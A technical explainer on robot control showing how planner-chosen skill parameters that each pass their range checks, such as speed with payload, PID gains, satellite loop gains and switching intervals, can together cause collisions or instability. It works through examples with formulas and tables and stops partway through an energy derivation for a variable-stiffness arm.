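# When skill parameters that are each within bounds are unsafe together

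## What does a planner adjust in a skill, and what do bounds on each parameter promise?

Many robots run on two layers of software. The upper layer is a planner, which can be an optimiser, a learned policy or a language model. It decides what the robot does next, such as driving to a door, pressing on a surface or picking up a block. The lower layer is a set of skills, the motion routines and low-level controllers that turn each decision into motor commands many times a second. A skill has parameters, such as speed, target position or stiffness, which the planner sets whenever it calls the skill. A bad value can make the robot shake, overshoot or hit something, so designers usually give each parameter a lower and an upper limit. But the robot's motion depends on all the parameters together, so a combination of values that are each within their limits can still be dangerous.

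The layers usually run at different speeds. In *SOMA* (2026), where a four-legged robot manipulates stacks of objects, the upper policy runs ten times a second, the walking policy beneath it runs fifty times a second, and a controller on the robot drives each joint towards the walking policy's target position. The walking policy is the skill here, and it stays frozen while the upper policy trains. A fixed rescaling maps the upper policy's commands onto the walking policy's operating limits.

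Skills of this kind use a feedback controller, which measures some quantity, compares it with the value it should reach (the setpoint) and acts on the difference (the error). In the simplest version, the action is u = Ke, where e is the error and K is the gain. If an arm joint is at 20 degrees and its setpoint is 30, the error is 10 degrees, and the motor pushes twice as hard with K = 2 as with K = 1. A higher gain makes the joint respond faster, but if the motor or the sensor lags, the joint can overshoot the setpoint and swing back and forth. Many controllers add a term for the accumulated past error and another for how fast the error is changing, which makes them PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controllers.

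Commercial robot arms expose the same kinds of parameters. Universal Robots' support page *ServoJ command* (2021) describes a command that steers an arm's joints in real time. The caller supplies a setpoint of six joint angles, a duration for which the command controls the arm, a gain between 100 and 2000, and a "lookahead time" between 0.03 and 0.2 seconds. The command uses the lookahead time to project the arm's current position forward at its current velocity. A short lookahead time gives fast reactions, while a long one prevents overshoot.

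Time can also be the main thing a planner chooses. *Hierarchical Approaches for Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space* (2018) reviews earlier work in which Rachelson, Fabiani and Garcia made a waiting time the parameter of every action, and Sharma, Lakshminarayanan and Ravindran let the learner choose how many steps to repeat an action.

Some research systems also let the planner set the arm's stiffness. In *Impedance Primitive-augmented Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks*, Berjaoui Tahmaz, Prakash and Kober (2025) trained a policy for a Franka Emika Panda arm that picks a skill such as reach, grasp or push, and sets its target position, a stiffness along each of three axes and one for rotation. Stiffness is a gain that sets how hard the arm pushes back towards its target when something holds it away. The system computes the damping, the resistance to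 motion that stops a stiff arm from bouncing, from the stiffness with the formula D = 2√K. The researchers say they did this to leave fewer numbers to learn, but it also prevents the policy from pairing a high stiffness with too little damping.

In Berjaoui Tahmaz and colleagues' system, the policy cannot choose a new stiffness until a skill finishes. They therefore added a second controller, which raises the stiffness as the tracking error grows and lowers it as the joints use more energy. The policy chooses only the starting value, and a range check when the skill is called would not cover the values that follow.

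### How reinforcement learning describes the choice

Much of the formal language for adjustable skills comes from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that improve their behaviour by trial and reward. In *Learning Parameterized Skills*, da Silva, Konidaris and Barto (2012) defined a parameterized skill as a function from a description of the task to the numbers that a controller needs for that task. They tested this on a simulated three-link arm that throws darts. The target's two coordinates describe the task, and the controller needs 37 numbers: a release time, a goal for the movement, and 35 weights that shape the path, which a PID controller then tracks. The researchers learned good throws for sample targets and fitted models that predict all 37 numbers for a new target. With models fitted to five example throws, the prediction for an unseen target needed two further rounds of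 improvement before the dart hit.

They fitted a separate model for each of the 37 numbers, and acknowledge in a footnote that this treats the numbers as roughly independent given the task. Where that assumption is false, they suggest using one model to predict the whole vector. In a later experiment, reported in *Learning Parameterized Motor Skills on a Humanoid Robot*, da Silva, Baldassarre and colleagues used the child-sized iCub robot and a throw with seven parameters, including the speed of torso rotation and the extension of the elbow. They measured where the balls landed as well as the error in each predicted parameter, because small parameter errors do not guarantee a good throw. Both experiments were about accuracy, and the only consequence of a bad throw was a miss. But the same difficulty applies to safety limits, because checking each number separately may not show how the whole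 motion will turn out.

*Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions* (Masson, Ranchod and Konidaris, 2015) models the choice of skill and the choice of its parameters together, as a parameterized-action Markov decision process. The model has a finite list of actions. Each action a has its own set Xₐ of permitted parameter vectors, and a decision is a pair (a, x) with x in Xₐ. The policy first draws an action with probability πᵈ(a|s) and then draws parameters for it with probability πᵃ(x|s), where s is the state, the robot's present condition as far as it affects what happens next. The set Xₐ does not depend on the state, so a vector permitted in one state is permitted in every state, and the policy has to learn when to avoid it.

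In one experiment by Masson and colleagues, a simulated footballer can shoot at any point h along the goal line, and a keeper stands between the ball and the goal. Good shots lie to the left and right of the keeper, with bad ones in between, and the bad stretch moves as the keeper moves. Even with this single parameter, one lower and one upper limit can't exclude the bad shots and keep the good ones on both sides. Masson and colleagues split the action into two, shoot left and shoot right.

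### A robot that has to stop in time

We can define the remaining terms using a mobile robot whose skill, "drive forward", has three parameters. The planner sets a speed v between 0.2 and 2 m/s, a replanning interval T between 0.1 and 1 second, and a braking deceleration b between 1 and 3 m/s². T is how long the robot continues before replanning. A planner may well have reason to vary all three, since a long interval saves computation and gentle braking keeps a load from sliding.

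In the worst case the robot travels for the whole interval before it reacts, which takes it a distance vT. Braking from speed v then lasts v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2 and adds v²/(2b). So the robot needs a clear distance ahead of more than

vT + v²/(2b).

This is a special case of a condition in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016). The paper uses a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that a robot never hits a stationary obstacle if it accelerates only when the obstacle is further away than v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv), and otherwise brakes. Here ε is the longest delay between control decisions and A is the greatest acceleration during that delay. Setting A = 0 and ε = T gives the condition above. The proof covers all values of the symbols, and it applies to a real robot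 as long as the robot behaves like the model.

Suppose the defaults are v = 1, T = 0.2 and b = 2, and the robot has 2 m clear in front of it. The table shows what happens when the parameters change from their defaults to their worst permitted values, alone and in combination.

| v (m/s) | T (s) | b (m/s²) | Distance needed | Safe with 2 m clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.45 m | yes (defaults) |
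| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.4 m | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 m | yes |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 m | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 m | yes |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.4 m | no |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 m | no |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 m | no |

A setting θ = (θ₁, …, θₙ) assigns a value to every parameter. The box B = [l₁, u₁] × … × [lₙ, uₙ] is the set of settings that the separate limits allow, where lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper bounds on parameter i. For this robot, θ = (v, T, b) and B = [0.2, 2] × [0.1, 1] × [1, 3].

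The admissible set Adm(s) contains every setting θ in B for which the skill, started in state s, stays safe under every disturbance that the stated assumptions permit. For the mobile robot, the relevant part of the state is the clear distance d, and Adm(d) contains every (v, T, b) in the box with vT + v²/(2b) < d.

A value c for parameter i is safe one at a time in state s if it is safe while every other parameter keeps its default. Formally, replacing the i-th entry of the default setting θ⁰ with c must give a setting in Adm(s). With 2 m clear, every value in the three ranges is safe one at a time, since the worst of them needs 1.4 m.

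A setting is jointly unsafe if each of its values is safe on its own but the setting as a whole lies outside Adm(s). For example, v = 2, T = 1, b = 2 exceeds the safe limit by a metre. With 2 m clear, jointly unsafe settings take up roughly a tenth of the box's volume, so a tester would soon find one by drawing settings at random, but would never find one by varying one parameter at a time from the defaults.

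Which settings are safe depends on the clear distance ahead. With 5 m clear, every setting in the box is safe, because the worst corner needs only 4 m. Between 1.4 and 4 m, changing any one parameter from its default is safe, but some combinations within the box are unsafe. With 1 m clear, a speed of 2 m/s is unsafe on its own, and so is an interval of 1 second. Below 0.45 m, the defaults are unsafe too. The robot passes through all these distances as it approaches a wall, while its box stays the same.

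Whether a value is safe when only that parameter changes also depends on the other parameters' defaults. If the default were T = 0.8, a speed of 2 m/s would need 2.6 m and would fail the single-parameter test with 2 m clear.

Whether a setting is admissible depends as much on the assumptions about disturbances as on the state, so a claim of admissibility is incomplete without both. Mitsch and colleagues give a second version of their condition for obstacles that move at speeds up to V, which requires the robot to come to rest before contact. With no acceleration, this version adds V(T + v/b) to the required distance. If a person may walk towards the robot at 1 m/s, the required distance rises from 0.45 m to 1.15 m with the default settings, and from 1.4 m to 2.6 m with v = 2 and the other defaults unchanged.

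### What a range check catches

A range check guarantees that each parameter stays within its bounds, however badly the planner malfunctions. It blocks a speed of 50 m/s, for example, or a braking value of zero, which would make the stopping distance infinite. The check needs no model of the robot and takes almost no computation. It is enough on its own for any requirement that involves a single parameter. If a rule caps the commanded speed at 2 m/s, the upper bound on v enforces the rule in every state.

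Bounds on each parameter do not guarantee that a combination of values is safe, or that a value suits the present state. The servoj command, used on commercial robots, is an example. Universal Robots warns that the arm may vibrate or become unstable when the gain is high or the lookahead short, and that the risk is greatest with noisy targets or slow updates. The warning is on the same page as the permitted ranges and is not limited to values outside them. No range is given for the quality or timing of the incoming targets, and the warning does not quantify the danger for any particular pair of values.

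According to *Energy-Based Policy Orchestration* (2026), a low-level command can also match the planner's target geometrically and still be physically impossible for the robot, because the target does not encode fast physical changes. The proposed method does not change the target. Instead, while the robot runs, the method compares several low-level policies and the goals each could receive. It executes the policy-goal pair with the lowest "energy", a learned score that is low when the robot is likely to stay within its physical abilities while tracking the target.

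Standard robot software makes it easy to check each parameter separately but leaves checking them together to the developer. In ROS (the Robot Operating System), a widely used open-source toolkit, a developer can attach a description to each parameter. *ParameterDescriptor* allows at most one numerical range, which *FloatingPointRange* defines as inclusive lower and upper values plus a step size. Any other constraint, such as the suggested example "only prime numbers", goes into a plain-English text field that a person can read but that is not checked automatically.

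A developer can still test parameters jointly. ROS's *Parameters* describes an optional function that a developer can register in the current version of the toolkit. It receives the list of upcoming parameter changes and can reject them. A planner can also submit several values that must succeed or fail together. An ordinary request can succeed for some values and fail for others, which can leave the robot with a combination that nobody chose. For the mobile robot, the function could be a single line that compares the stopping distance, vT + v²/(2b), with the measured clear distance. For servoj, the developer would first have to find out which combinations of gain, lookahead time and incoming target rate make the arm vibrate.

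## Why can parameters that are each safe be unsafe together?

The mobile robot fails at v = 2, T = 1 because a high speed and a long interval both lengthen the stopping distance. Similar limits on combinations of parameters apply to feedback controllers, but they are harder to notice because the robot has no sensor that measures how close it is to instability. In every case below, the settings stay constant for the whole motion, so the danger comes from the values themselves, not from when the planner changes them.

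### Gains that multiply each other

A PID controller has a proportional gain kp, an integral gain ki and a derivative gain kd. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *RouthSearch*, analyse this controller on a simple plant, the engineers' word for whatever a controller acts on:

x″ + a₂x′ + a₁x = u.

Here x is a position, x′ its velocity and x″ its acceleration. The constant a₂ represents friction, a₁ represents any natural springiness, and u is the controller's push:

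u = kp·e + ki·∫e dt + kd·e′,

where e is the setpoint minus x. Substituting the second equation into the first and differentiating once removes the integral. If the setpoint is constant, the result is an equation for the error alone:

e‴ + (kd + a₂)e″ + (kp + a₁)e′ + ki·e = 0.

The controller is stable if every solution of this equation shrinks to zero. The Routh-Hurwitz criterion, a standard test from the nineteenth century, settles the matter from the coefficients without solving the equation. It requires kp + a₁, kd + a₂ and ki all to be positive, and it also requires

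(kp + a₁)(kd + a₂) > ki.

The last inequality comes from the borderline case, in which the error oscillates forever without growing or shrinking. We substitute e = cos ωt into the error equation. The sine terms cancel only if ω² = kp + a₁, and the cosine terms cancel only if ki = (kd + a₂)ω², so ki = (kp + a₁)(kd + a₂). The oscillations die out if ki is smaller than this and grow if it is larger.

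The product also has a physical explanation. The integral term depends on past errors, so it keeps pushing after the plant has passed the setpoint. In a swing of frequency ω, this late push acts like negative friction of size ki/ω², while real friction and the derivative term together provide positive friction of size kd + a₂. A higher kp makes the plant swing faster, which gives the integral less time to build up during each swing. The highest safe ki therefore depends on both kp and kd.

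Suppose the plant has a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 0.2, and the default gains are kp = 1, ki = 0.2 and kd = 0.3. A planner may lower kp to 0.7, raise ki to 0.3 and lower kd to 0.2. There are eight combinations of the old and new values:

| kp | ki | kd | kp(kd + 0.2) | Must exceed | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | yes (defaults) |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.20 | yes |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | yes |
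| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | yes |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.30 | yes |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.20 | yes |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | yes |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.30 | no |

Each change is stable on its own, and so is every pair of changes. Only the combination of all three is unstable, so a tester who tried every pair would still miss it. Random tests would rarely find it either, because the unstable region is a small wedge in one corner that takes up about 1/640 of the box. In the mobile robot's box, roughly a tenth of the settings were jointly unsafe with 2 m clear.

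The instability also develops slowly. If time is in seconds, each swing lasts about 7.5 seconds and is about 9% larger than the one before, so the error doubles roughly once a minute. With the defaults, each swing is about 40% as large as the previous one. A ten-second trial would cover little more than one swing, so the unstable controller could easily be mistaken for one that is a bit slow to settle.

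The plant's own friction enters the inequality in the same way as kd. If a₂ were 0.1 instead of 0.2, then kp = 0.7 and ki = 0.3 would be unstable with the default kd, again because 0.28 is less than 0.30. Wear or fresh grease in a joint can therefore make a safe pair of values unsafe. *Exact PID and PI Gain Regions for Uncertain Non-Affine MIMO Systems* (2026) includes the case of a linear plant with one input, where the designer knows only limits on the two coefficients and a minimum strength for the actuator. The paper proves that if the inequalities hold for the worst plant within those limits, the one with the most destabilising coefficients and the weakest actuator, then all the others are stable too. This test still compares a product of two gain terms with the third gain, so uncertainty shrinks the safe region but does not turn it into a box.

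The simple plant has no delay and no limit on motor force, so raising kp or kd never destabilises it. On a real arm, a high gain can cause vibration, as Universal Robots warns for servoj. Wang and colleagues use the inequality as a starting point for testing drones and report that the real boundary can lie far from the theoretical one. The example still shows that gains that are each within bounds can be unstable together even in a system as simple as one mass with friction, run by the most common controller in industry.

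### Loops that interfere with each other

A robot usually runs several feedback loops at once, for instance one per joint. Engineers have long judged a single loop by its gain margin, the factor by which its gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) gives an example with a gain of 25 and a margin of 3.6. The cubic inequality above gives the same margin. For the plant in this example it becomes 10 × 10 > 10 + K, so the gain K can rise to 90, which is 3.6 times 25.

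The usual way to extend a single-loop test to several loops is to vary one gain while the others keep their nominal values. This is the same as testing parameter values for safety one at a time. Skogestad and Postlethwaite's textbook *Multivariable Feedback Control* (2005) uses a spinning satellite, an example from Doyle's work, to show that this procedure can be badly misleading.

The satellite is a cylinder that spins steadily about its long axis, as MathWorks' *MIMO Stability Margins for Spinning Satellite* describes it. Two torques, u₁ and u₂, control its rotation rates ω₁ and ω₂ about the other two axes. Because of the spin, each rate affects the other:

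ω₁′ = aω₂ + u₁

ω₂′ = −aω₁ + u₂

The constant a is the strength of this coupling, and a = 10 in the example. The two measured signals are y₁ = ω₁ + aω₂ and y₂ = ω₂ − aω₁, and the controller applies u₁ = −y₁ and u₂ = −y₂. The coupling terms then cancel exactly, which leaves ω₁′ = −ω₁ and ω₂′ = −ω₂. Both rates decay independently, as if the satellite had two separate loops.

Now let each torque differ from its intended value by a fraction, δ₁ for the first and δ₂ for the second, so that δ₁ = 0.1 means 10% too much. The cancellation is no longer exact:

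ω₁′ = −(1 + δ₁)ω₁ − aδ₁ω₂

ω₂′ = −(1 + δ₂)ω₂ + aδ₂ω₁

If only the first torque is wrong, δ₂ is zero and ω₂ still decays to zero, whatever ω₁ does. Nothing then drives ω₁, so it decays too. This holds however large δ₁ becomes, so the first loop has an infinite gain margin. The same argument applies to the second loop. Either torque alone could also fall by any amount less than 100% without causing instability.

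If both torques are wrong, each rate drives the other. The textbook finds that the satellite is then stable only if 2 + δ₁ + δ₂ is positive and

1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + (a² + 1)δ₁δ₂ > 0.

With a = 10, the last term is 101·δ₁δ₂. An error of +10% in one torque and −10% in the other gives 1 + 0.1 − 0.1 − 1.01 = −0.01, and the satellite is unstable. Testing one loop at a time misses this instability because either δ₁ or δ₂ is zero in each test, so the last term is always zero.

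With errors of ±10%, the satellite is barely over the stability boundary, and a disturbance takes more than two minutes to double. At ±20%, the disturbance doubles about every 0.7 seconds. The signs of the errors also matter, because if both torques are 20% too strong, the product of the errors is positive and the satellite is stable.

The example concerns actuator errors, but the equations would be the same if a planner set the two loop gains. If each gain could range from 0.8 to 1.2 around a default of 1, any value of one gain would be safe with the other at its default, but about a fifth of the combinations would be unstable. One of the two deviations could also come from the hardware. A planner that raises the first gain by 10% and leaves the second alone makes the satellite unstable if the second actuator is 10% weak. According to the textbook, every real system has some error of this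 kind.

Seiler and colleagues calculate a margin for both loops together. The satellite tolerates independent changes in the two input gains by factors between 0.905 and 1.105, whereas testing each loop separately gave a range from zero to infinity. If the two measurement gains can also vary, the range narrows to between 0.951 and 1.051.

A controller can also overshoot dangerously while remaining stable. The textbook's other example is an idealised distillation column, in which two flows control two product qualities. The controller inverts a model of the column so that each setpoint should move only its own output. An operator gradually raises the first setpoint from 0 to 1 and leaves the second at 0. If one flow changes by 20% more than the controller intends and the other by 20% less, both outputs climb to about 2.5 before settling at 1 and 0. The same equations give a peak of about 1.4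 when only the first flow is 20% too strong, and about 1.7 when only the second is 20% too weak. Equipment that could withstand outputs up to 2 would therefore be safe with either error alone but not with both. If both flows were 20% too strong, the column would simply respond 20% faster.

Even a single loop can have this weakness if its gain and delay vary together. Seiler and colleagues construct a loop that tolerates gain changes between factors of 0.2 and 2.1, or a phase lag of 45 degrees, when only one of them changes. Both are comfortable margins by ordinary standards, but a small change in gain combined with a small lag makes the loop unstable. They note that controllers designed by hand rarely had enough freedom to develop this problem. Automated design has that freedom, and an optimiser can improve both separate margins while making the loop more fragile to combined changes. Their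 warning is about controller design, but it would apply equally to a planner that searches over settings and relies on separate checks to reject the bad ones.

### Speed and mass in a collision

Parameters can also be unsafe together because they count toward the same physical limit, as in the rules for robots that work within reach of people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set limits for contact between robots and people in a 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that ISO kept these limits unchanged in Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, the current safety standard for industrial robot applications. The limits are based largely on pain thresholds that researchers at the University of Mainz measured in 100 healthy adults across 29 regions of the body.

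The planner has to choose a safe speed before the robot touches anyone. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), robots that rely on detecting contact react too slowly to reduce the first spike of force by much, so an unrestricted speed would be unsafe even if the robot stopped on contact.

The calculation treats the collision as one mass hitting another through a spring. The robot has an effective mass m_R, the body part has an effective mass m_H, and the spring, with stiffness k, stands for the soft tissue. When the robot arrives at speed v, the tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed. At that moment the spring holds an energy of ½μv², where

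μ = m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H).

A spring that presses with force F holds an energy of F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal and inserting the highest permitted force, F_max, gives the highest permitted speed:

v_max = F_max / √(μk).

ISO/TS 15066 approximates the robot's effective mass as m_R = M/2 + m_L, where M is the mass of the robot's moving parts and m_L is the payload, including the tool. A heavier payload raises μ, the reduced mass of the robot and the person it contacts, and so lowers the permitted speed.

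*Safe physical HRI* (2019) calculates the permitted speed for a robot arm that hits a person's chest. For the chest, the specification gives an effective mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and a pressure limit equivalent to 240 N over a contact area of 1 cm². The arm's moving parts weigh 23.9 kg and it carries nothing, so m_R is half that, 11.95 kg, and the permitted speed is 0.50 m/s. The chest can absorb 1.15 joules before the force reaches 240 N.

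Suppose this arm has a "carry" skill with a default speed of 0.35 m/s and no payload by default, and the planner may choose speeds up to 0.48 m/s and objects up to 10 kg. The formula then gives:

| Speed (m/s) | Payload (kg) | Energy into the chest (J) | Peak force (N) | Within 240 N? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.56 | 168 | yes (defaults) |
| 0.48 | 0 | 1.06 | 230 | yes |
| 0.35 | 10 | 0.87 | 208 | yes |
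| 0.48 | 10 | 1.63 | 286 | no |

The top speed is acceptable with an empty gripper, and the heaviest object is acceptable at the default speed, but together they exceed the force limit by 19%. With 10 kg in the gripper, the permitted speed falls from 0.50 to 0.40 m/s.

The payload's effect on the permitted speed depends on which part of the body the robot hits. Zanella and colleagues list an effective mass of 2 kg for the forearm and 75 kg for the thigh, because a standing person's leg cannot easily recoil. With this arm, a 10 kg payload lowers the permitted speed by only about 3% for the forearm, which gives way whatever the robot weighs, and by about 22% for the thigh. If the body part is trapped against a wall or table and cannot move, μ equals the robot's own effective mass and the reduction is about 26%. ISO/TS 15066 has no separate mass formula for this case, and Zanella and colleagues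 recommend adding one.

The shape of the tool also affects the permitted speed, because under a pressure limit the permitted force is proportional to the contact area. A tool that touches the chest over only 0.5 cm² would halve the permitted speed, to 0.25 m/s without a payload. When a planner picks the tool, the object and the speed, all three choices affect the same limit.

Engineers dispute several parts of this model. Approximating the effective mass as half the robot's mass is usually cautious, as *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) also notes. But Zanella and colleagues point out that the true effective mass depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact, and that in some postures it exceeds the approximation, which makes the calculated speed too high.

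There is also disagreement over which force limit applies. For the back of the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) cites a limit of 280 N in the first half-second of contact and 140 N afterwards. According to *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022), the higher limit can be read as covering either the early phase of any contact or only contacts from which the person can withdraw within half a second. Since the permitted speed is proportional to the permitted force, applying the lower limit halves the permitted speed. These disputes change the numbers in the table, but in every case a heavier load requires a lower speed.

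The terminology of the 2025 standard reflects the same dependence. Zanella and colleagues explain that ISO moved away from the idea of a collaborative robot, and that only a complete application can now count as collaborative. A robot that is safe carrying a foam block at 0.48 m/s may be unacceptable carrying a steel casting under the same speed limit.

### Why separate limits cannot express these conditions

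In each case, the safe limit on one parameter depends on the values of the others. In the PID example, ki has to stay below (kp + a₁)(kd + a₂), which is 0.5 with the default kp and kd but 0.28 with the lower values. On the satellite, the second torque can fall by almost 100% when the first is exact, by 17% when the first is 5% too strong, and by less than 10% when the first is 10% too strong. The arm's speed limit falls as its payload increases. A range check, however, uses a fixed number for each limit.

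A box matches the admissible set exactly only if the safety condition splits into separate conditions on each parameter. Otherwise, the designer must either allow some unsafe settings or exclude some safe ones. For example, capping ki at 0.5 allows the unstable setting in the last row of the PID table. Capping it just below 0.28 excludes that setting, but also excludes ki = 0.3 with the default kp and kd, which is comfortably stable.

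Dangerous combinations are easier to recognise in some cases than in others. In the PID model, lower kp, lower kd and higher ki always bring the controller closer to instability. In a collision, more speed and more mass always mean more force. In both cases, a designer who wants to check the corners of the allowed ranges can easily tell in advance which corner is worst. In the satellite, raising the first gain is harmless or dangerous depending on whether the second is high or low, so no one direction of change is always worse.

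A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by changing what the planner chooses. The planner could set the ratio r = ki / [(kp + a₁)(kd + a₂)] instead of ki, and the skill would calculate ki from r. With positive gains, the joint condition then becomes 0 < r < 1, which an ordinary range check can enforce. Berjaoui Tahmaz and colleagues' rule that computes damping from stiffness has a similar effect. The method works only as well as the designer knows a₁ and a₂. For the carrying arm, the corresponding ratio would also depend on the payload and on which part of a person's body is in the way.

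## When do the timing and order of changes make safe settings unsafe?

A planner also changes settings while the robot moves, and a sequence of changes can make the robot unstable even if each setting is stable when held constant. The settings were fixed in the PID, satellite and collision examples, so a check that rules out those failures can still miss this one.

### Switching between stable settings

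Liberzon and Morse (1999), in *Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems*, define a switched system as a family of continuous-time systems together with a rule that governs the switching between them. In a two-layer robot, each setting of a skill gives one member of the family, and the planner supplies the rule. The best-known example of how switching goes wrong comes from the control theorist Michael Branicky. Heemels, De Schutter and colleagues (2010), in *Stability analysis and controller synthesis for hybrid dynamical systems*, use it to show that engineers can't judge a switched system by testing its members separately. The state has two components, x₁ and x₂, and both should settle at zero:

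x₁′ = −x₁ + b·x₂

x₂′ = −c·x₁ − x₂

Setting 1 has b = 10 and c = 100, and setting 2 has b = 100 and c = 10. Under either setting, the state spirals in towards the origin, circling it about five times a second and shrinking by 63% every second. The state shrinks at the same rate under every other setting with b and c between 10 and 100, so a range check on b and c allows only settings that are stable when held constant.

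Setting 1's spiral follows an ellipse about 3.2 times as tall as it is wide, and setting 2's follows one about 3.2 times as wide as it is tall. If the state starts on the horizontal axis under setting 1, a quarter turn takes it to the top or bottom of the tall ellipse, 3.2 times as far from the origin. If the planner then changes to setting 2, the state is on the short axis of the wide ellipse, and the next quarter turn takes it another 3.2 times as far out. Each quarter turn takes 0.05 seconds, and the inward spiral reduces the distance by only 5% in that time. If the planner keeps changing settings every quarter turn, the state's distance from the origin therefore grows about ninefold every 0.1 seconds.

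In Heemels and colleagues' version, the rule looks at the state and changes the setting whenever x₁ or x₂ crosses zero. But a planner that ignores the state and alternates on a fixed clock can do the same damage. From almost any starting point, the state eventually changes by the following factor in each cycle of two changes:

| Time in each setting (s) | Factor per cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|
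| 0.05 | 9.0 | grows |
| 0.10 | 0.82 | shrinks |
| 0.15 | 7.4 | grows |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | shrinks |
| 1.14 | 1.02 | grows slowly |

Alternating every 0.1 seconds is harmless because half a turn brings the state back to the same line through the origin, slightly closer in. Branicky (1995), in *Studies in Hybrid Systems*, uses a version of the pair that runs ten times slower and gives two more switching rules that keep it stable. The first swaps the quadrants where the two settings apply, so that every quarter turn pulls the state inwards. The second uses one setting above a line through the origin and the other below it, and works for any such line.

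An engineer who tested only the intervals of 0.1 and 0.2 seconds in the table would find both stable and might wrongly assume that every interval between them is too. Testing many more intervals would solve the problem in this example, because the worst switching pattern for a system with two state variables is either constant or periodic. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) shows that this does not hold in general. A robot arm with several joints has more than two state variables, since each joint has a position and a velocity, so a planner that passes every test with regular patterns could still destabilise the arm with an irregular one.

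### How long must a setting last?

The standard remedy is a minimum dwell time. To find it, we measure the state under each setting with a quantity that always falls while that setting is active. Engineers call this a Lyapunov function, and it works like an energy. For the two settings above,

V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² and V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂²

both work. Differentiating V₁ under setting 1 gives V₁′ = −2V₁, because the terms in b and c cancel, and in the same way V₂′ = −2V₂ under setting 2. After T seconds in one setting, its function has fallen by a factor of e^(−2T).

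When the planner changes settings, the state stays where it is but the measure changes. At worst, the new function is μ times the old one, and here μ = 10, since V₁ is ten times V₂ on the horizontal axis. From one change to the next, the measure therefore grows by at most μe^(−2T). It shrinks if

T > ln μ / 2 = ln 10 / 2 ≈ 1.15 seconds.

In general, the dwell time has to exceed ln μ divided by the decay rate of the Lyapunov functions. This bound is often longer than necessary, because the worst jump may never coincide with the slowest decay. For this pair it is nearly exact, because the state still grows when the two alternate every 1.14 seconds (last row of the table).

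A planner that has to hold each setting for 1.15 seconds cannot react to anything faster. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999), point out a worse cost. A fixed dwell time keeps a badly chosen controller running until the time is up, and with a nonlinear plant the state can run off to infinity before then. They replace the fixed minimum with an average. In any interval of length t, the number of changes N must satisfy

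N ≤ N₀ + t/τ,

where τ is the average dwell time and N₀, the chatter bound, allows for short bursts. N changes multiply the measure by at most μᴺ, while the decay over the whole interval multiplies it by e^(−2t) in this example. Substituting the limit on N gives a total factor of at most

μ^N₀ · e^((ln μ/τ − 2)t).

The exponent is negative if τ > ln μ / 2, the same threshold as before. *Stabilizing switching signals for switched linear systems* (2013) also gives this threshold and notes that N₀ = 1 corresponds to a fixed dwell time.

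The factor μ^N₀ comes from allowing bursts of changes. It does not affect whether the state eventually settles, but it can be very large. With N₀ = 5, the rule permits five changes 0.05 seconds apart, which can carry the state in Branicky's example about 250 times further from the origin before the decay takes over. A robot near a wall would hit it before settling. Stability only concerns where the motion ends, so a designer who relies on an average dwell time has to work out separately how far the state can go before then.

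The formula's threshold is valid both as a fixed minimum and as an average, but not every dwell time is. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives an example of a dwell time that guarantees stability as a fixed minimum but not as an average. A designer who found by another method that one second between changes is enough therefore can't assume that an average of one second is also enough.

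Hespanha and Morse also show how a supervisor, the part of their system that chooses among controllers, can keep its changes infrequent on average without a clock. It gives each candidate an error score and switches only when the current controller's score exceeds the lowest score by a set percentage, so small differences caused by noise do not trigger changes. A planner that ranks settings by predicted cost could follow the same rule.

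The planner can change settings as often as needed, with no minimum dwell time, if one Lyapunov function decreases under every setting, because then μ = 1 and ln μ = 0. Heemels and colleagues explain that such a function exists exactly when the system is uniformly stable under arbitrary switching, but that it can be hard to construct. Branicky's two settings have no such function, because switching between them can make the system unstable.

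Another option is to check the state at each change. Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, proves that the system is stable if, whenever it returns to a setting, that setting's Lyapunov function is lower than when the system last left it. The planner would need to store only one number per setting. However, the proof requires a finite number of settings, and Branicky's thesis notes that the theorem fails with infinitely many. A planner that picks gains from a continuous range may never use exactly the same setting twice, in which case the check would never apply. Limiting the planner to a short list of tested settings avoids this problem but makes its adjustments coarser.

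### Raising the stiffness of a displaced arm

In Branicky's example the damage builds up over several changes. With an arm of adjustable stiffness, one change can be enough. Consider one axis of the arm, with mass m, damping d and stiffness k, at a distance x from its target:

m·x″ + d·x′ + k·x = F,

where F is any force from outside, such as a person's hand. The controller behaves like a spring, so the total energy is E = ½m·x′² + ½k·x². If k can change over time, differentiating E and substituting the equation of motion gives

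E′ = F·x′ − d·x′² + ½k′·x².

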